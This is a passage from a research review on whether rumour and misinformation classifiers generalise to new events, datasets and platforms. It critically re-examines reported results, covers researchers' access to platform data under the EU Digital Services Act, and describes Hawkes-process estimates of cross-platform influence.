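Accuracy fell in both directions, which suggests that the main difficulty is unfamiliar topics rather than a steady change in how people write. Bi-GCN also lost most of its advantage over BERT, which uses only text. Its lead fell from 22 points with a random split to five on later tweets in Twitter15, and from 26 to 11 in Twitter16. On later Weibo messages, it was about five points behind BERT.

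The losses on Weibo may be smaller because of how the dataset was built, if its non-rumours do come from news media. A simple classifier that used only data from the posters' profiles, and nothing about the claims, was 93.6% accurate on later Weibo messages. It was only 68% accurate on earlier ones, so even profile data was an unstable cue.

Another classifier used only the comments and was 93.8% accurate on later messages. Comments on false rumours contained more words such as "false", "really?" and "truth", so a classifier can succeed on a new topic because other users have already questioned the claim.

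### Holding out whole events

A chronological split can still put tweets about the same event in both the training and test sets if they fall on either side of the cut-off date. Leave-one-event-out testing prevents this by using each event in turn as the test set. PHEME suits this method because its conversations are grouped by event. Mu and colleagues report that BERT's macro F1 for separating rumours from non-rumours was 70.7 in this test, compared with 84.8 for a random split.

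Judging whether a rumour is true is much harder. Kochkina and Liakata used a network that processes the text along each branch of a conversation. Its accuracy on PHEME's three classes was 27.8% when whole events were held out for testing, below the 33% expected from guessing. With random folds, the same kind of network scored 67.1% on Twitter15 and 75.5% on Twitter16, even though those datasets have four classes.

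The researchers also set aside the conversations that their method identified as likely to be misclassified, so that a human fact-checker could handle them. Removing 1,057 conversations raised accuracy on PHEME to 39.9% but lowered macro F1 from 0.225 to 0.196. The network's uncertainty estimates were therefore not enough to make it reliable on new events.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*, report a higher score for a text-only model trained on several related tasks, such as detecting clickbait. Its accuracy was 92.9% in an ordinary test on PHEME and 64.7% with events held out, though the training also differed somewhat. Their version of PHEME has two classes, and 63% of its rumours are true, so the model may mostly have predicted the larger class. Its macro F1 of only 44.7% would fit that explanation.

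Wu and Hooi made the broadest comparison, testing four text models and four propagation models, including Bi-GCN and the top-down recursive network, on class-balanced data with four labels. Each range in the table covers the eight models' accuracies, each averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Same events in training and test | Separate events |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
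| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Bi-GCN was the best of the eight classifiers on separate events in all three datasets, but this does not show that the links helped. A simpler network, which averages the words of the original post and its replies and ignores the links, did better than Bi-GCN on both Twitter datasets. It was 48.7% accurate on Twitter15, compared with Bi-GCN's 42.8%, but did much worse than Bi-GCN on PHEME.

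Classifiers can still use shortcuts when the training and test events are separate. The creators of Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined tweets from several sources, some of which supplied only one class. Wu and Hooi trained a classifier on two numbers, the number of responses to a tweet and the time they spanned. With separate events, it was 44.2% accurate on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, better than all eight models. On PHEME, which has a single source, it was 26.9% accurate, about the same as guessing. Its success on Twitter15 and Twitter16 therefore probably reflects how their creators collected the tweets, not a general difference in how true and false messages spread.

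There is little evidence that classifiers using only the shape of a rumour's spread work better on unseen rumours. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested such classifiers on rumours kept out of the training data, and the scores were low.

It is still common to test classifiers on events that also appear in their training data. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 20% of PHEME's conversations for testing and does not mention keeping training and test events separate. The abstract of *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) reports results on five standard datasets and on early detection, but none on events left out of training.

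### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing a classifier on a different dataset changes the events and often how researchers chose and labelled the messages. Ni and colleagues trained BERT separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. They used only tweets or headlines, with no propagation data. The table shows each version's F1 scores on the five datasets.

| Trained on | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
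|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 89.6 | 60.6 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Twitter16 | 47.7 | 91.1 | 40.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| PHEME | 45.7 | 25.8 | 84.3 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| GossipCop | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 37.3 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 86.4 |

Ni and colleagues describe the results on other datasets as worse than random. Many of the scores are, but a classifier can score that low by giving nearly every message the same label. If the figures are macro F1, as they appear to be, labelling everything false would score 29 on PolitiFact, almost exactly what the Twitter16 model scored. In a separate test with 100 false common-sense statements and 100 true ones, such as "Human blood is generally red", the same model labelled 198 of the 200 false.

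Another problem with the PHEME results is that Ni and colleagues treated the dataset's "rumour" and "non-rumour" labels as if they meant "false" and "true", as Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*. It is therefore not surprising that the PHEME model failed on Twitter16.

Kochkina and colleagues avoided this mismatch and also tested models that use conversation trees. Bi-GCN was 88.6% accurate when they trained and tested it on Twitter15, but 40.0% when they trained it on PHEME and tested it on Twitter15. When they trained it on Twitter15 and tested it on PHEME, it scored 17.9%. Different class sizes contribute to the low score, since non-rumours make up 63% of PHEME but only about a quarter of Twitter15. BERT, which used only the original tweet, scored 37.7% and 15.2% in the same two tests, so using the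 conversation tree helped little when the dataset changed.

They also collected 775 Twitter conversations about COVID-19 from 2020, several years after the other datasets. Bi-GCN was 20.4% accurate on these after training on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME's rumours together. Part of this failure comes from the labels, because the classifier could answer "unverified" or "non-rumour", but every COVID-19 conversation was labelled either true or false.

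Classifiers that don't use the text can also do poorly on other datasets. Han, Karunasekeran and Leckie (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection*, trained a graph network on retweet cascades, timing and profile data such as follower counts. When they trained and tested it on the same collection, it was 81% accurate on PolitiFact and 84% on GossipCop, but it did poorly when they trained it on one and tested it on the other. They attribute this to large differences in the number of nodes and links in the graphs. The two collections also differ in topic and in how their creators labelled the real stories.

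### Adapting to new events

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier further on labelled examples of the new messages. But when Han and colleagues continued training their network on a second collection, it got worse at classifying the first. They then tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier data. With the strongest penalty they tested, a network trained on PolitiFact and then on GossipCop was 73.7% accurate on PolitiFact and 75.0% on GossipCop. These results were more even, but still seven to nine points below those of separate networks for each collection. The method also needs many labelled stories from the new collection, so it does not help with an event that has just begun.

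Kochkina and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They added three labelled conversations for each COVID-19 claim to the training data, which raised Bi-GCN's accuracy from 20% to 52% and BERT's from 3% to 60%. The best model, a version of BERT trained on COVID-19 tweets, reached 62%. But 62% of the conversations in the full collection are false, so a program that labelled everything false would be about as accurate. With the extra examples, Bi-GCN found only 1% of the true messages. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which labels were common.

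Wu and Hooi's own method, Publisher Style Aggregation, needs no labels from the new event. It collects the posts in the dataset by the account that published the message and adds features of their style to those of the message. It does not use the links in the tree. The last column of the table compares its gain over the best existing model with the loss caused by separating events.

| Dataset | Best model, same events | Best existing model, separate events | With publisher style | Share of loss recovered |
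|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 89.2% | 42.8% | 61.8% | 41% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 44.3% | 64.9% | 45% |
| PHEME | 69.2% | 43.4% | 46.3% | 11% |

An account's record is legitimate evidence, but the gains on the Twitter datasets may be partly another form of leakage. Most publishers in Twitter15 posted tweets with only one label, and some of the tweets came from verified news accounts that the creators had added to balance the classes. A model that recognises such an account can often give the right label without evaluating the claim. The much smaller gain on PHEME fits this explanation. The method also has little information to use when an account has no other posts in the data.

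Other researchers use unlabelled messages, which are easier to collect. *Graph Representation Learning with Massive Unlabeled Data for Rumor Detection* (2025) reports that general methods for learning from unlabelled graphs can match or beat methods designed specifically for rumours. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) treats unlabelled messages as non-rumours and tries to detect rumours as anomalies, because the small, balanced datasets do not reflect what circulates on a platform. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) adapts a classifier while it is in use. It gives uncertain items provisional labels based on similar items that the classifier labels confidently. This method is for news videos, not propagation trees, and it could spread errors if the classifier is confidently wrong about a new event.

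Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, tested a method that does use propagation trees. Their model, FNDCD, tries to reduce the influence of training examples whose labels depend on a particular event or topic. It repeats these steps:

1. Estimate how well the current model predicts each tree's label from its text and links, and how well it predicts the links from the text.
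2. Use these estimates and a preset starting value to calculate the probability that the example is free of such bias.
3. Train the model again, giving more weight to examples with a high probability.

Suppose an example starts with a 0.7 probability of being unbiased, and the combined likelihood of its tree's label and links is 0.8 if it is unbiased and 0.4 if it is biased. The probability that it is unbiased is then (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4), or 82%. If the first likelihood is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the probability falls to 37%. A possible weakness is that examples with an obvious shortcut, such as tweets naming Paul Walker, are also easy to predict, so they could get a high weight.

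Gong and colleagues trained the models on general messages and tested them on COVID-19 messages without using any labels from the new topic. The training and test messages also differed in platform (Twitter or Weibo) and language.

| Accuracy | COVID-19 messages on Weibo | COVID-19 messages on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" (calculated from the counts) | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Bi-GCN | 56.9% | 61.6% |
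| Best existing model | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| FNDCD | 75.4% | 69.3% |

None of the existing models beat the program that always answers "fake", but FNDCD beat it by 12 points on Weibo and six on Twitter. On Twitter, however, FNDCD's F1 score for true news was 0.51, lower than a text-only language model's 0.59. The comparison includes no classifier trained on COVID-19 messages, so it does not show what share of the loss FNDCD recovered.

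## Do the classifiers work on a platform other than the one they were trained on?

Nearly all the classifiers described so far learned from Twitter or Weibo data. A claim that one of them works across platforms can mean that researchers trained the same kind of model from scratch on another platform's messages (retraining), combined data from several platforms (pooling), or trained a model on one platform and used it unchanged on another (transfer). Only transfer would help someone who has no labelled messages from the new platform.

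Classifiers transferred to a new platform usually do better than guessing, but they seem to rely mostly on the text and only a little on the propagation tree. Retraining them on the new platform generally works. Pooling training data from several platforms has improved results by a few points at best.

### Retraining, and a test on Telegram

Bian and colleagues trained Bi-GCN separately on Twitter and Weibo, so its high scores on both are an example of retraining. Cai and Zafarani's shape-only tests are another example, and different measurements seemed to matter on the two platforms. Cui and colleagues call their training on conversation trees generalisable across platforms, but they explain that they mean only that the method can learn from each platform's data, without requiring one model to work on all of them. The method requires only that replies form a tree, as they typically do on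 Reddit, YouTube and TikTok too, but the researchers tested it only on Twitter and Weibo.

*MisinfoTeleGraph* (Kalkbrenner, Solopova and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to Telegram, a messaging service whose public channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's messages. The data cover 13,845 German channels and about 5.7 million messages from October 2022 to May 2024. A program compared messages with claims from fact-checks and newspaper articles, and gave a message the claim's label if their similarity exceeded 0.7. A manual check confirmed about 68% of these matches. The main training collection has 742 labelled messages, 632 of them misinformation and 110 factual.

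The graph has two kinds of node, messages and channels. Each message links to its channel, and each forwarded copy links to the original. The channels and messages form one large network, so the graph is closer to a diffusion network than to a set of propagation trees. A four-layer graph neural network combined information from up to four steps away. The text-only model had just one trainable layer on top of the same text encodings.

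The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing, even when one class is much larger. If factual messages are the target, TP and FN are the numbers of them that the model labels correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FP are the same for misinformation. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

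The graph model scored 0.950 and the text model 0.691. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| | Graph model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual messages labelled correctly | 12 of 13 | 15 of 18 |
| Misinformation labelled correctly | 46 of 46 | 50 of 56 |
| Errors | 1 of 59 | 9 of 74 |
| MCC | 0.950 | 0.691 |

The two models apparently had different test sets, and both sets were tiny. When Kalkbrenner and colleagues removed view and subscriber counts from the graph model's input, its score fell to 0.901, a difference of one more error. In another of their experiments, a configuration that seems identical to the winning one scored only 0.828. How the network combined neighbours mattered more. The winning version processed them in sequence with a recurrent network, while a version that averaged them scored 0.363, far below the text model.

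The graph model may also have learned which channels tend to post misleading messages. A message's channel and all the other messages in that channel are within four steps of it in the graph, and the channel's features include an encoding of its name or description. The graph includes channels named after the newspapers *Welt* and *Bild*, and many of the factual labels probably come from matches with newspaper articles. If those channels supply many of the factual examples, a model could label those examples correctly from the channel alone. It would then fail on a new channel, or when a usually reliable channel posts something false.

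Forwarding may also put copies and lightly edited versions of the same message in both the training and test sets, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer test would hold out entire channels, keep all copies of a message in the same set, and include a version of the graph model with no links. The gain from a similar model was much smaller on Twitter, where these problems may take a different form. Kalkbrenner and colleagues cite an F1 score of 61.5% for the model that inspired theirs, against 57.9% for text alone.

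### Pooling evidence from X, YouTube and Reddit

A claim often circulates on several platforms, and a classifier could use the responses from all of them. In *MPPFND*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) took claims from the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes, searched X, YouTube and Reddit for the claims' headlines, and collected the responses to the posts they found. Each graph's root is the claim rather than a post, so one graph can merge several conversations, as in FakeNewsNet.

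They reduced the fact-checkers' verdicts to true and false, but used different cutoffs. PolitiFact's "half-true" counts as true, while everything below "mostly true" on Snopes counts as false. A partly true claim can therefore get either label, depending on which site checked it.

The numbers of trees in this table follow from the published totals and averages:

| Platform | False claims: trees | Average size | True claims: trees | Average size |
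|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,328 | 304 | 317 | 146 |
| X | about 1,455 | 6.5 | about 388 | 4.1 |
| Reddit | 91 | 322 | 18 | 331 |

On YouTube, the trees for false claims were about twice as large as those for true claims, and on X they were somewhat larger. There was no such difference on Reddit, but the Reddit data has only 18 trees for true claims, so a difference could easily be missed. The X trees are far smaller than those in Twitter15 and have little structure of any kind.

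The classifier, APSL, has a separate graph neural network for each platform. It first adjusts each comment's encoding with parameters specific to its platform. Each network then summarises its graph, and APSL weights the summaries by their estimated relevance to the claim and combines them with the claim's text. Zhao, Wei and colleagues balanced the two classes and used a random 20% of the claims for testing. The accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 501 claims.

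| Input | Accuracy | Correct, of 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text only | 67.1% | 336 |
| Text and X | 64.3% | 322 |
| Text and Reddit | 65.5% | 328 |
| Text and YouTube | 67.7% | 339 |
| Text, X and Reddit | 66.9% | 335 |
| Text, X and YouTube | 68.5% | 343 |
| Text, YouTube and Reddit | 68.5% | 343 |
| Text and all three platforms | 70.5% | 353 |

Using all three platforms gave 17 more correct answers than text alone, while adding only X gave 14 fewer. The Reddit results suggest that much of this is chance variation. The 109 Reddit trees cover at most about 3% of the claims, or roughly 10 to 15 of the 501 in the test set, but removing Reddit from the full model led to ten fewer correct answers. For the missing Reddit data alone to explain that drop, nearly every test claim with a Reddit tree would have had to change from right to wrong. More likely, retraining the model also changed its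 answers on other claims.

Many claims also seem to have had no tree. A test set of 501 claims implies a balanced sample of about 2,500, half of them true, but the collection has only about 720 trees for true claims. At least two fifths of the true claims would then have had no recorded response on any platform, so a classifier would have only their text to use.

A general language model was 69.5% accurate, with only five fewer correct answers than APSL. The paper calls it GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another. Both date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would do. Language models' training data may also have included the fact-checks, which would inflate their scores.

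Pooling can also mean training one classifier on a mixture of posts from different platforms. Liu and colleagues did this with RumourEval 2019, a collection of Twitter and Reddit conversations. Their model, MSuf, uses the text and timing of posts and comments, but not the links between posts. A language model rates how positive or negative the original post and each comment are, and MSuf calculates the difference between each comment's rating and the post's. It then averages these differences, along with encodings of the comments' text, within 25 periods, one for each of the first 24 hours and one for everything later. It combines the resulting series with the original post.

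MSuf's macro F1 on the mixed collection was 0.427, the highest in the comparison. But its accuracy was only 50.2%, and labelling every test conversation false would have scored 49.4%. The test set has only 81 conversations, and its mix of labels differs from that of the training set, where true rumours are the largest class. The experiment didn't include a version trained on one platform alone, so it doesn't show whether mixing the two helped.

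### Transfer from Twitter to Reddit

Liu and colleagues trained the models on the Twitter conversations in the same collection and tested them on the Reddit ones. They also tested them on new events, later messages and another dataset, and report the same ranking in every test. MSuf did best among the models that needed training. MDE, which compares the emotions in a post with those in its comments, came second, and Bi-GCN came last. A method that adds similar examples to a language model's instructions, without training it, lost little performance in any of the tests.

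Bi-GCN, the only model in this ranking that depends on the reply tree, did worst. MSuf and MDE use what people wrote, the emotion in it and, in MSuf's case, when they wrote it. This fits the idea that text and sentiment transfer better than structure, but does not establish it, because Bi-GCN also processes the words differently. The whole collection has only 445 conversations, so the models had few examples to learn from.

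### Transfer between Twitter and Weibo

Lin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Rumor Detection with Propagation Structure via Prompt Learning*, give more detailed evidence. "Zero-shot" means that the classifier gets no labelled training examples from the platform, language or topic on which the researchers test it. Their method builds on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages, and works as follows:

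1. Put the replies in order and join them to the original post. The language model can take in only about 30 replies, so the order determines which ones it receives.
2. Add a short English phrase with a blank in it, like "For this ___ story". The model's encoding of the blank becomes a summary of the message and its replies.
3. Leave the lower half of the language model unchanged, since it mostly handles the grammar of particular languages, and train the upper half, which deals more with meaning.
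4. Give the upper half each post's distance from the root and its relation to nearby posts (parent, child, or earlier or later sibling).
5. Compare the encoding of the blank with a typical encoding for rumours and one for non-rumours, both learned in training, and choose the closer one.

In the earlier conversation, Ben and Cara answer Ana, and Dev answers Ben. A breadth-first order takes all the direct replies first, giving Ben, Cara, Dev. A depth-first order follows each branch to its end, giving Ben, Dev, Cara. With a limit of two replies, the breadth-first order would leave out Dev, and the depth-first order would leave out Cara.

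The training collections were 4,649 Weibo events and 1,154 Twitter conversations. The Twitter counts match the false rumours and non-rumours in Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined, so the task was to separate rumours from ordinary posts rather than true rumours from false ones. The table shows macro F1 for the breadth-first version on messages about COVID-19, a topic absent from all the training data.

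| Test messages | Trained on Twitter | Trained on Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| 399 from Weibo, in Chinese | 71.9 | 86.8 |
| 400 from Twitter, in English | 54.0 | 69.7 |
| 1,699 from Twitter, in Cantonese and Arabic | 61.7 | 66.4 |

The classifier trained on Weibo did better than the one trained on Twitter on both platforms, by 15 points on the Weibo messages and 16 points on the English tweets. It did better on the tweets even though they differed from its training data in both platform and language. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the Weibo collection is larger. If so, the amount of training data can matter more than whether it comes from the right platform. Differences in how the collections' creators chose and labelled the messages could have a similar effect.

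The classifiers also transferred between platforms when the topic did not change to COVID-19. The model trained on Weibo was 69.6% accurate on the general Twitter collection, and the one trained on Twitter was 68.4% accurate on the general Weibo collection. Guessing would be 50% accurate, but in other studies, models trained on Weibo exceed 90% on the same Weibo collection.

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what carried over. For the transfer from Weibo to the Cantonese and Arabic tweets, the scores were:

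| Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66.4 |
| Without relations to nearby posts | 63.2 |
| Without distance from the root | 62.4 |
| Without any replies | 61.1 |
| With a different way of encoding the text | 43.3 |

Using a post's position in the tree added three or four points here, but only one or two in the transfer from English tweets. How the language model encoded the text made a difference of about 23 points. The method used no follower counts, user histories or retweets, so no information about the audience carried over. The classifier kept most of its accuracy even without the replies.

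The results aren't strictly zero-shot, because the researchers used 10% of each target collection to choose the model's settings. Adding 20 labelled messages from the target collection to the training data raised macro F1 considerably, to about 81 on the Weibo COVID-19 messages and 78 on the English ones. Someone who can label 20 messages from a new platform may gain more from doing so than from adding the position features.

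Other transfer results also vary widely. In Gong and colleagues' COVID-19 tests, which also changed the platform, no existing model did better than always answering "fake". *E-CaTCH* (2025) describes a model that was about 88% accurate on two other collections after training on Fakeddit, a set of Reddit posts. The model uses text, images and the timing of posts about an event, but not propagation trees. Its accuracy is not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' macro F1.

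### What changes in the tree

The losses may not come from a typical tree shape for each platform, because Lin and colleagues' data show large differences within platforms. Their general Twitter trees have an average depth of about 12, while their Twitter trees about COVID-19 have an average depth of 143. On Weibo, the COVID-19 trees are shallower, with an average depth of about four, compared with 50 in the general collection. The trees also differ greatly in size. Which messages the researchers collected, and for how long, can therefore change the trees more than the platform does.

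The platform still determines which tree shapes are possible. Suppose Ben comments on Ana's post, Cara answers Ben, and Dev answers Cara. If the platform records whom each user answered, the tree is a chain with a depth of 3. If it groups all the answers under Ben's comment, Cara and Dev are both one step below Ben, and the depth is 2. As with different reconstruction rules, a classifier could wrongly treat this difference in depth as a difference between true and false messages.

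Differences in sharing tools also affect whether a classifier works on another platform. On Telegram, channels rather than individual users do the forwarding, and their roles differ. In Kalkbrenner and colleagues' data, the channel AUF1 has 12,966 outgoing forwards and three incoming ones, while Tagesereignisse der Offenbarung has 1,084 outgoing and 12,533 incoming. A position at the centre of many forwards may therefore reflect the channel's role more than the message. Nielsen and McConville's Twitter model worked best with two layers, while the Telegram model needed four, probably because information has to pass through a message to get from one channel to another.

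The order in which a platform displays comments can also affect the shape of the tree. If popular comments are at the top, more people will read and answer them, so a few branches may grow large while the rest get few replies. A chronological list would probably spread the replies differently. Cui and colleagues name recommendation algorithms as one likely source of platform differences, along with users' age, language and background.

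Ranking may also affect the researchers' copy if they download only the first few hundred comments. In the MPPFND data, the largest tree widths on Reddit are exactly 300 for false claims and 200 for true ones, and the largest for true claims on YouTube is 600. These round numbers suggest a limit on collection, but Zhao, Wei and colleagues do not mention one. A limit would truncate the largest trees and could hide a difference in size between true and false claims on Reddit.

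Even the same feature of the comments' wording can suggest a false claim on one platform and a true one on another. On Reddit, comments on false claims resembled the claim more closely than comments on true claims did, but on YouTube they resembled it less. Comments on false claims were shorter than those on true claims on X and YouTube, but not on Reddit. Emotions differed between true and false claims on Reddit and X, but hardly at all on YouTube. A classifier that had learned on YouTube to associate off-topic comments with false claims would therefore tend to misjudge claims on Reddit. These contrasts are uncertain because there were few true claims on Reddit.

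### Access to platform data

Researchers need comparable data from several platforms to separate these effects, and such data have become harder to get. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying posts on its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Lin and colleagues had used Twitter's academic access to collect the replies to their Cantonese and Arabic messages, so a team extending their dataset today would have to get the data another way.

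The main legal route to platform data in Europe is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms, those reaching at least 10% of the EU's population each month, to provide data to researchers. The EU added Reddit to this group in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July, the European Commission had accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and research access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026), so the deadline is in January 2027.

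Under Article 40(12) of the law, researchers apply to the platform itself for access to public data. Applications for non-public data fall under Article 40(4) and are decided by national regulators, mostly in Ireland, where most of the platforms have their EU base. Records of how a user came across a post before sharing it would probably count as non-public. They could reveal much of the path that is missing from public retweet data.

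By September 2026, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to a talk that month by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Platforms define public data differently and have different application procedures. Applicants for non-public data must study a systemic risk to the EU, meet strict data-protection standards and apply separately for each platform. A team comparing trees on X, YouTube and Reddit would need three approvals and could receive three different kinds of data.

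Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, ran into this problem when measuring how common misinformation was on six platforms in March and April 2025. They requested data under the Act, but only LinkedIn provided random samples. For the other platforms, they searched for about 100 keywords per language, using the platforms' own search functions or licensed tools. The choice of keywords could add more uncertainty to their estimates than ordinary sampling error did.

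That study didn't test classifiers, but the same problem affects transfer experiments. Suppose a team trains a classifier on complete Twitter conversations from before 2023 and tests it on Reddit discussions found through a search that favours popular posts. The Reddit discussions may be larger because Reddit users talk more, or because the search left out smaller ones. To separate the two explanations, the team would need to select messages from both platforms in the same way, for example by drawing random samples of posts about the same claims.

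## Can a message be followed from one platform to another?

Even complete data from two platforms would rarely contain a record connecting a post on one to a post on the other. Retweets and Telegram forwards usually name their source, but someone who reads a claim on Telegram and types it into X leaves no such record. Within one platform, researchers start from a known list of users who shared the same post. Between platforms, they first have to decide which posts contain the same message, then infer from the timing whether one led to another. Current methods can match posts fairly well and can often predict where a story will appear next, but they can't show that it came from the platform where it appeared first.

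### Matching posts by link or by meaning

The simplest way to match messages across platforms is to look for a shared web address. This method is exact and works in any language, but it misses screenshots, reworded claims and posts without links, which together can be the great majority of posts. Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Narrative Divide* that only 0.65% of a sample of X users from the 2024 US election had shared any link.

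The alternative is to match posts by meaning, grouping those with similar language-model encodings. This can bring together a hashtag-filled post on X and a spoken TikTok video that both falsely claim the US disaster agency FEMA blocked aid after Hurricane Helene. The result depends on how similar two posts must be to be grouped. A loose threshold may merge "FEMA is slow" with "FEMA is seizing supplies", or a claim with its denial, while a strict one may split a single claim into several, making it seem to start later than it did.

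Researchers can also use shared links and similar text together. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) describes earlier work that did this to connect activity on Facebook, X and Telegram.

### Estimating influence with Hawkes processes

Once researchers have matched the posts, they can look for patterns in the timing. A Hawkes process is a model of events that come in bursts. Each community has a background rate of posts, and each post temporarily raises the rate of later posts in its own community and in others. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *The Web Centipede*, used this model to estimate how Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan influenced each other's news links. Written with slightly simpler symbols, the expected number of posts in community k during time interval t is

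λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ Σₛ nⱼ(s) × Wⱼₖ × Gⱼₖ(t − s)

where s runs over the earlier intervals. The background rate is μₖ, and nⱼ(s) is the number of posts in community j during interval s. The weight Wⱼₖ is the average number of extra posts in k that one post in j causes. Gⱼₖ spreads those extra posts over the following intervals and adds up to 1.

Suppose X has a background rate of 0.2 posts an hour about some story. Each Telegram post causes 0.5 posts on X on average, and each X post causes 0.4 more on X. In both cases, 60% of the effect comes in the next hour, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Four people post the story on Telegram in hour 1, and one person posts it on X in hour 2. The expected numbers of posts on X are:

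- **Hour 2:** 0.2 + (4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.4
- **Hour 3:** 0.2 + (4 × 0.5 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 1.04

If someone posts the story on X in hour 3, the model gives a 58% probability (0.6/1.04) that a Telegram post caused it, 23% that the earlier X post did, and 19% that it came from the background. In practice, the researcher has only the posting times and uses a program to search for the rates and weights that best explain them.

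Zannettou and colleagues collected links to 45 mainstream and 54 "alternative" news sites, such as Breitbart and Infowars, from June 2016 to February 2017. Because the labels apply to whole sites, the study does not show whether false articles spread differently from true ones. The model covered eight communities: Twitter, 4chan's politics board /pol/, and six Reddit forums, including The_Donald, whose members supported Donald Trump. The researchers fitted it separately to each of 7,725 links, using one-minute intervals and assuming that a post's effect lasts at most 12 hours.

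To estimate the share of one community's posts that another caused, Zannettou and colleagues multiplied the weight by the number of posts in the causing community and divided by the number in the affected one. By this measure, The_Donald caused 2.72% of the tweets with alternative news links, and /pol/ caused 1.96%. They consider this a large influence for such small communities. But both communities had higher shares for mainstream links (2.97% and 3.01%), so the figures are not evidence that they were especially effective at bringing alternative news to Twitter.

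The weights may contain little information. The model has 64 weights for each link, but there were only about 20 posts per link on average. That is too few to determine the weights, so the estimates must depend heavily on the fitting method's starting assumptions. The average weights between different communities were all similar, ranging from 0.044 to 0.080. The estimated shares therefore mostly reflect how much each community posted. The_Donald had 7,797 posts with alternative links, compared with 23,172 tweets, so a mid-range weight of 0.06 would be enough to give it a share of 2.0%.

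The Twitter data were also a 1% sample. If a Reddit user copied a link from one of the missing tweets, the model would attribute the Reddit post to something else. The sample also makes links seem to reach Twitter later than they did, because the first sampled tweet containing a link is usually not the first one posted. This weakens the finding that 51% of the alternative news links that reached all three platforms appeared first on the selected Reddit forums.

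Later studies used the method on other kinds of content. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) tracked images on Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and the social network Gab. It reports that /pol/ had a large influence because it posted so many memes, while The_Donald was the most efficient at spreading memes to other platforms. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) applied the same kind of model to a single antisemitic image.

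In *Partial Mobilization*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) matched text from 732 Telegram channels and 16 news websites, most of them Russian, by meaning instead of by link. They had only publication dates for the articles, so they counted posts by day. Using a Hawkes model, they estimated that Telegram may have influenced 26.7% of the content on one site, ukraina.ru, and that it influenced ura.news less than any other site. Yet 25.6% of ura.news's topics had appeared on Telegram at least a day earlier, one of the highest shares in the study. A site can therefore have a low Hawkes estimate even when many of its topics appeared on Telegram first. Hanley and Durumeric say it is largely infeasible to know definitively whether the Telegram posts caused the later articles.

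Outside events can also be mistaken for influence between communities. Zannettou and colleagues argue that the background rate accounts for sources outside the model, such as Facebook. But this rate is constant for each link, while outside attention usually comes in bursts. If a television report prompts people in every community to post within a few hours, the model can explain the burst only as influence between communities. *Stochastics of News Article Propagation* (2026) partly addresses this in a model of news articles, where the outside rate starts high and declines as the story ages, but a second television report a week later would still look like influence.

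### Predicting where a narrative will appear next

Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, tried to predict a story's next appearance without first establishing who influenced whom. They used 5.7 million posts by 991,000 users from April to November 2024: 2.0 million from X, 1.7 million from Telegram, 1.5 million from TikTok and 0.45 million from Truth Social, the platform Trump founded. They identified past cases in three steps:

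1. **Extract the claims.** A language model, Llama 3, restated each post or video transcript as plain claims. Two people checked 200 of these and judged that 91.5% kept the original meaning. A classifier could identify the platform from the original text 67% of the time, but from the extracted claims only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four platforms.
2. **Group them into narratives.** A narrative is a set of posts about the same issue or event. A second program put claims together if their similarity was at least 0.90 out of 1, which produced 10,679 narratives.
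3. **Find emergences.** A narrative emerges on a target platform if it appeared on another platform at least 48 hours earlier and reaches at least ten posts on the target. This happened with 2,943 narratives, or 27.6%.

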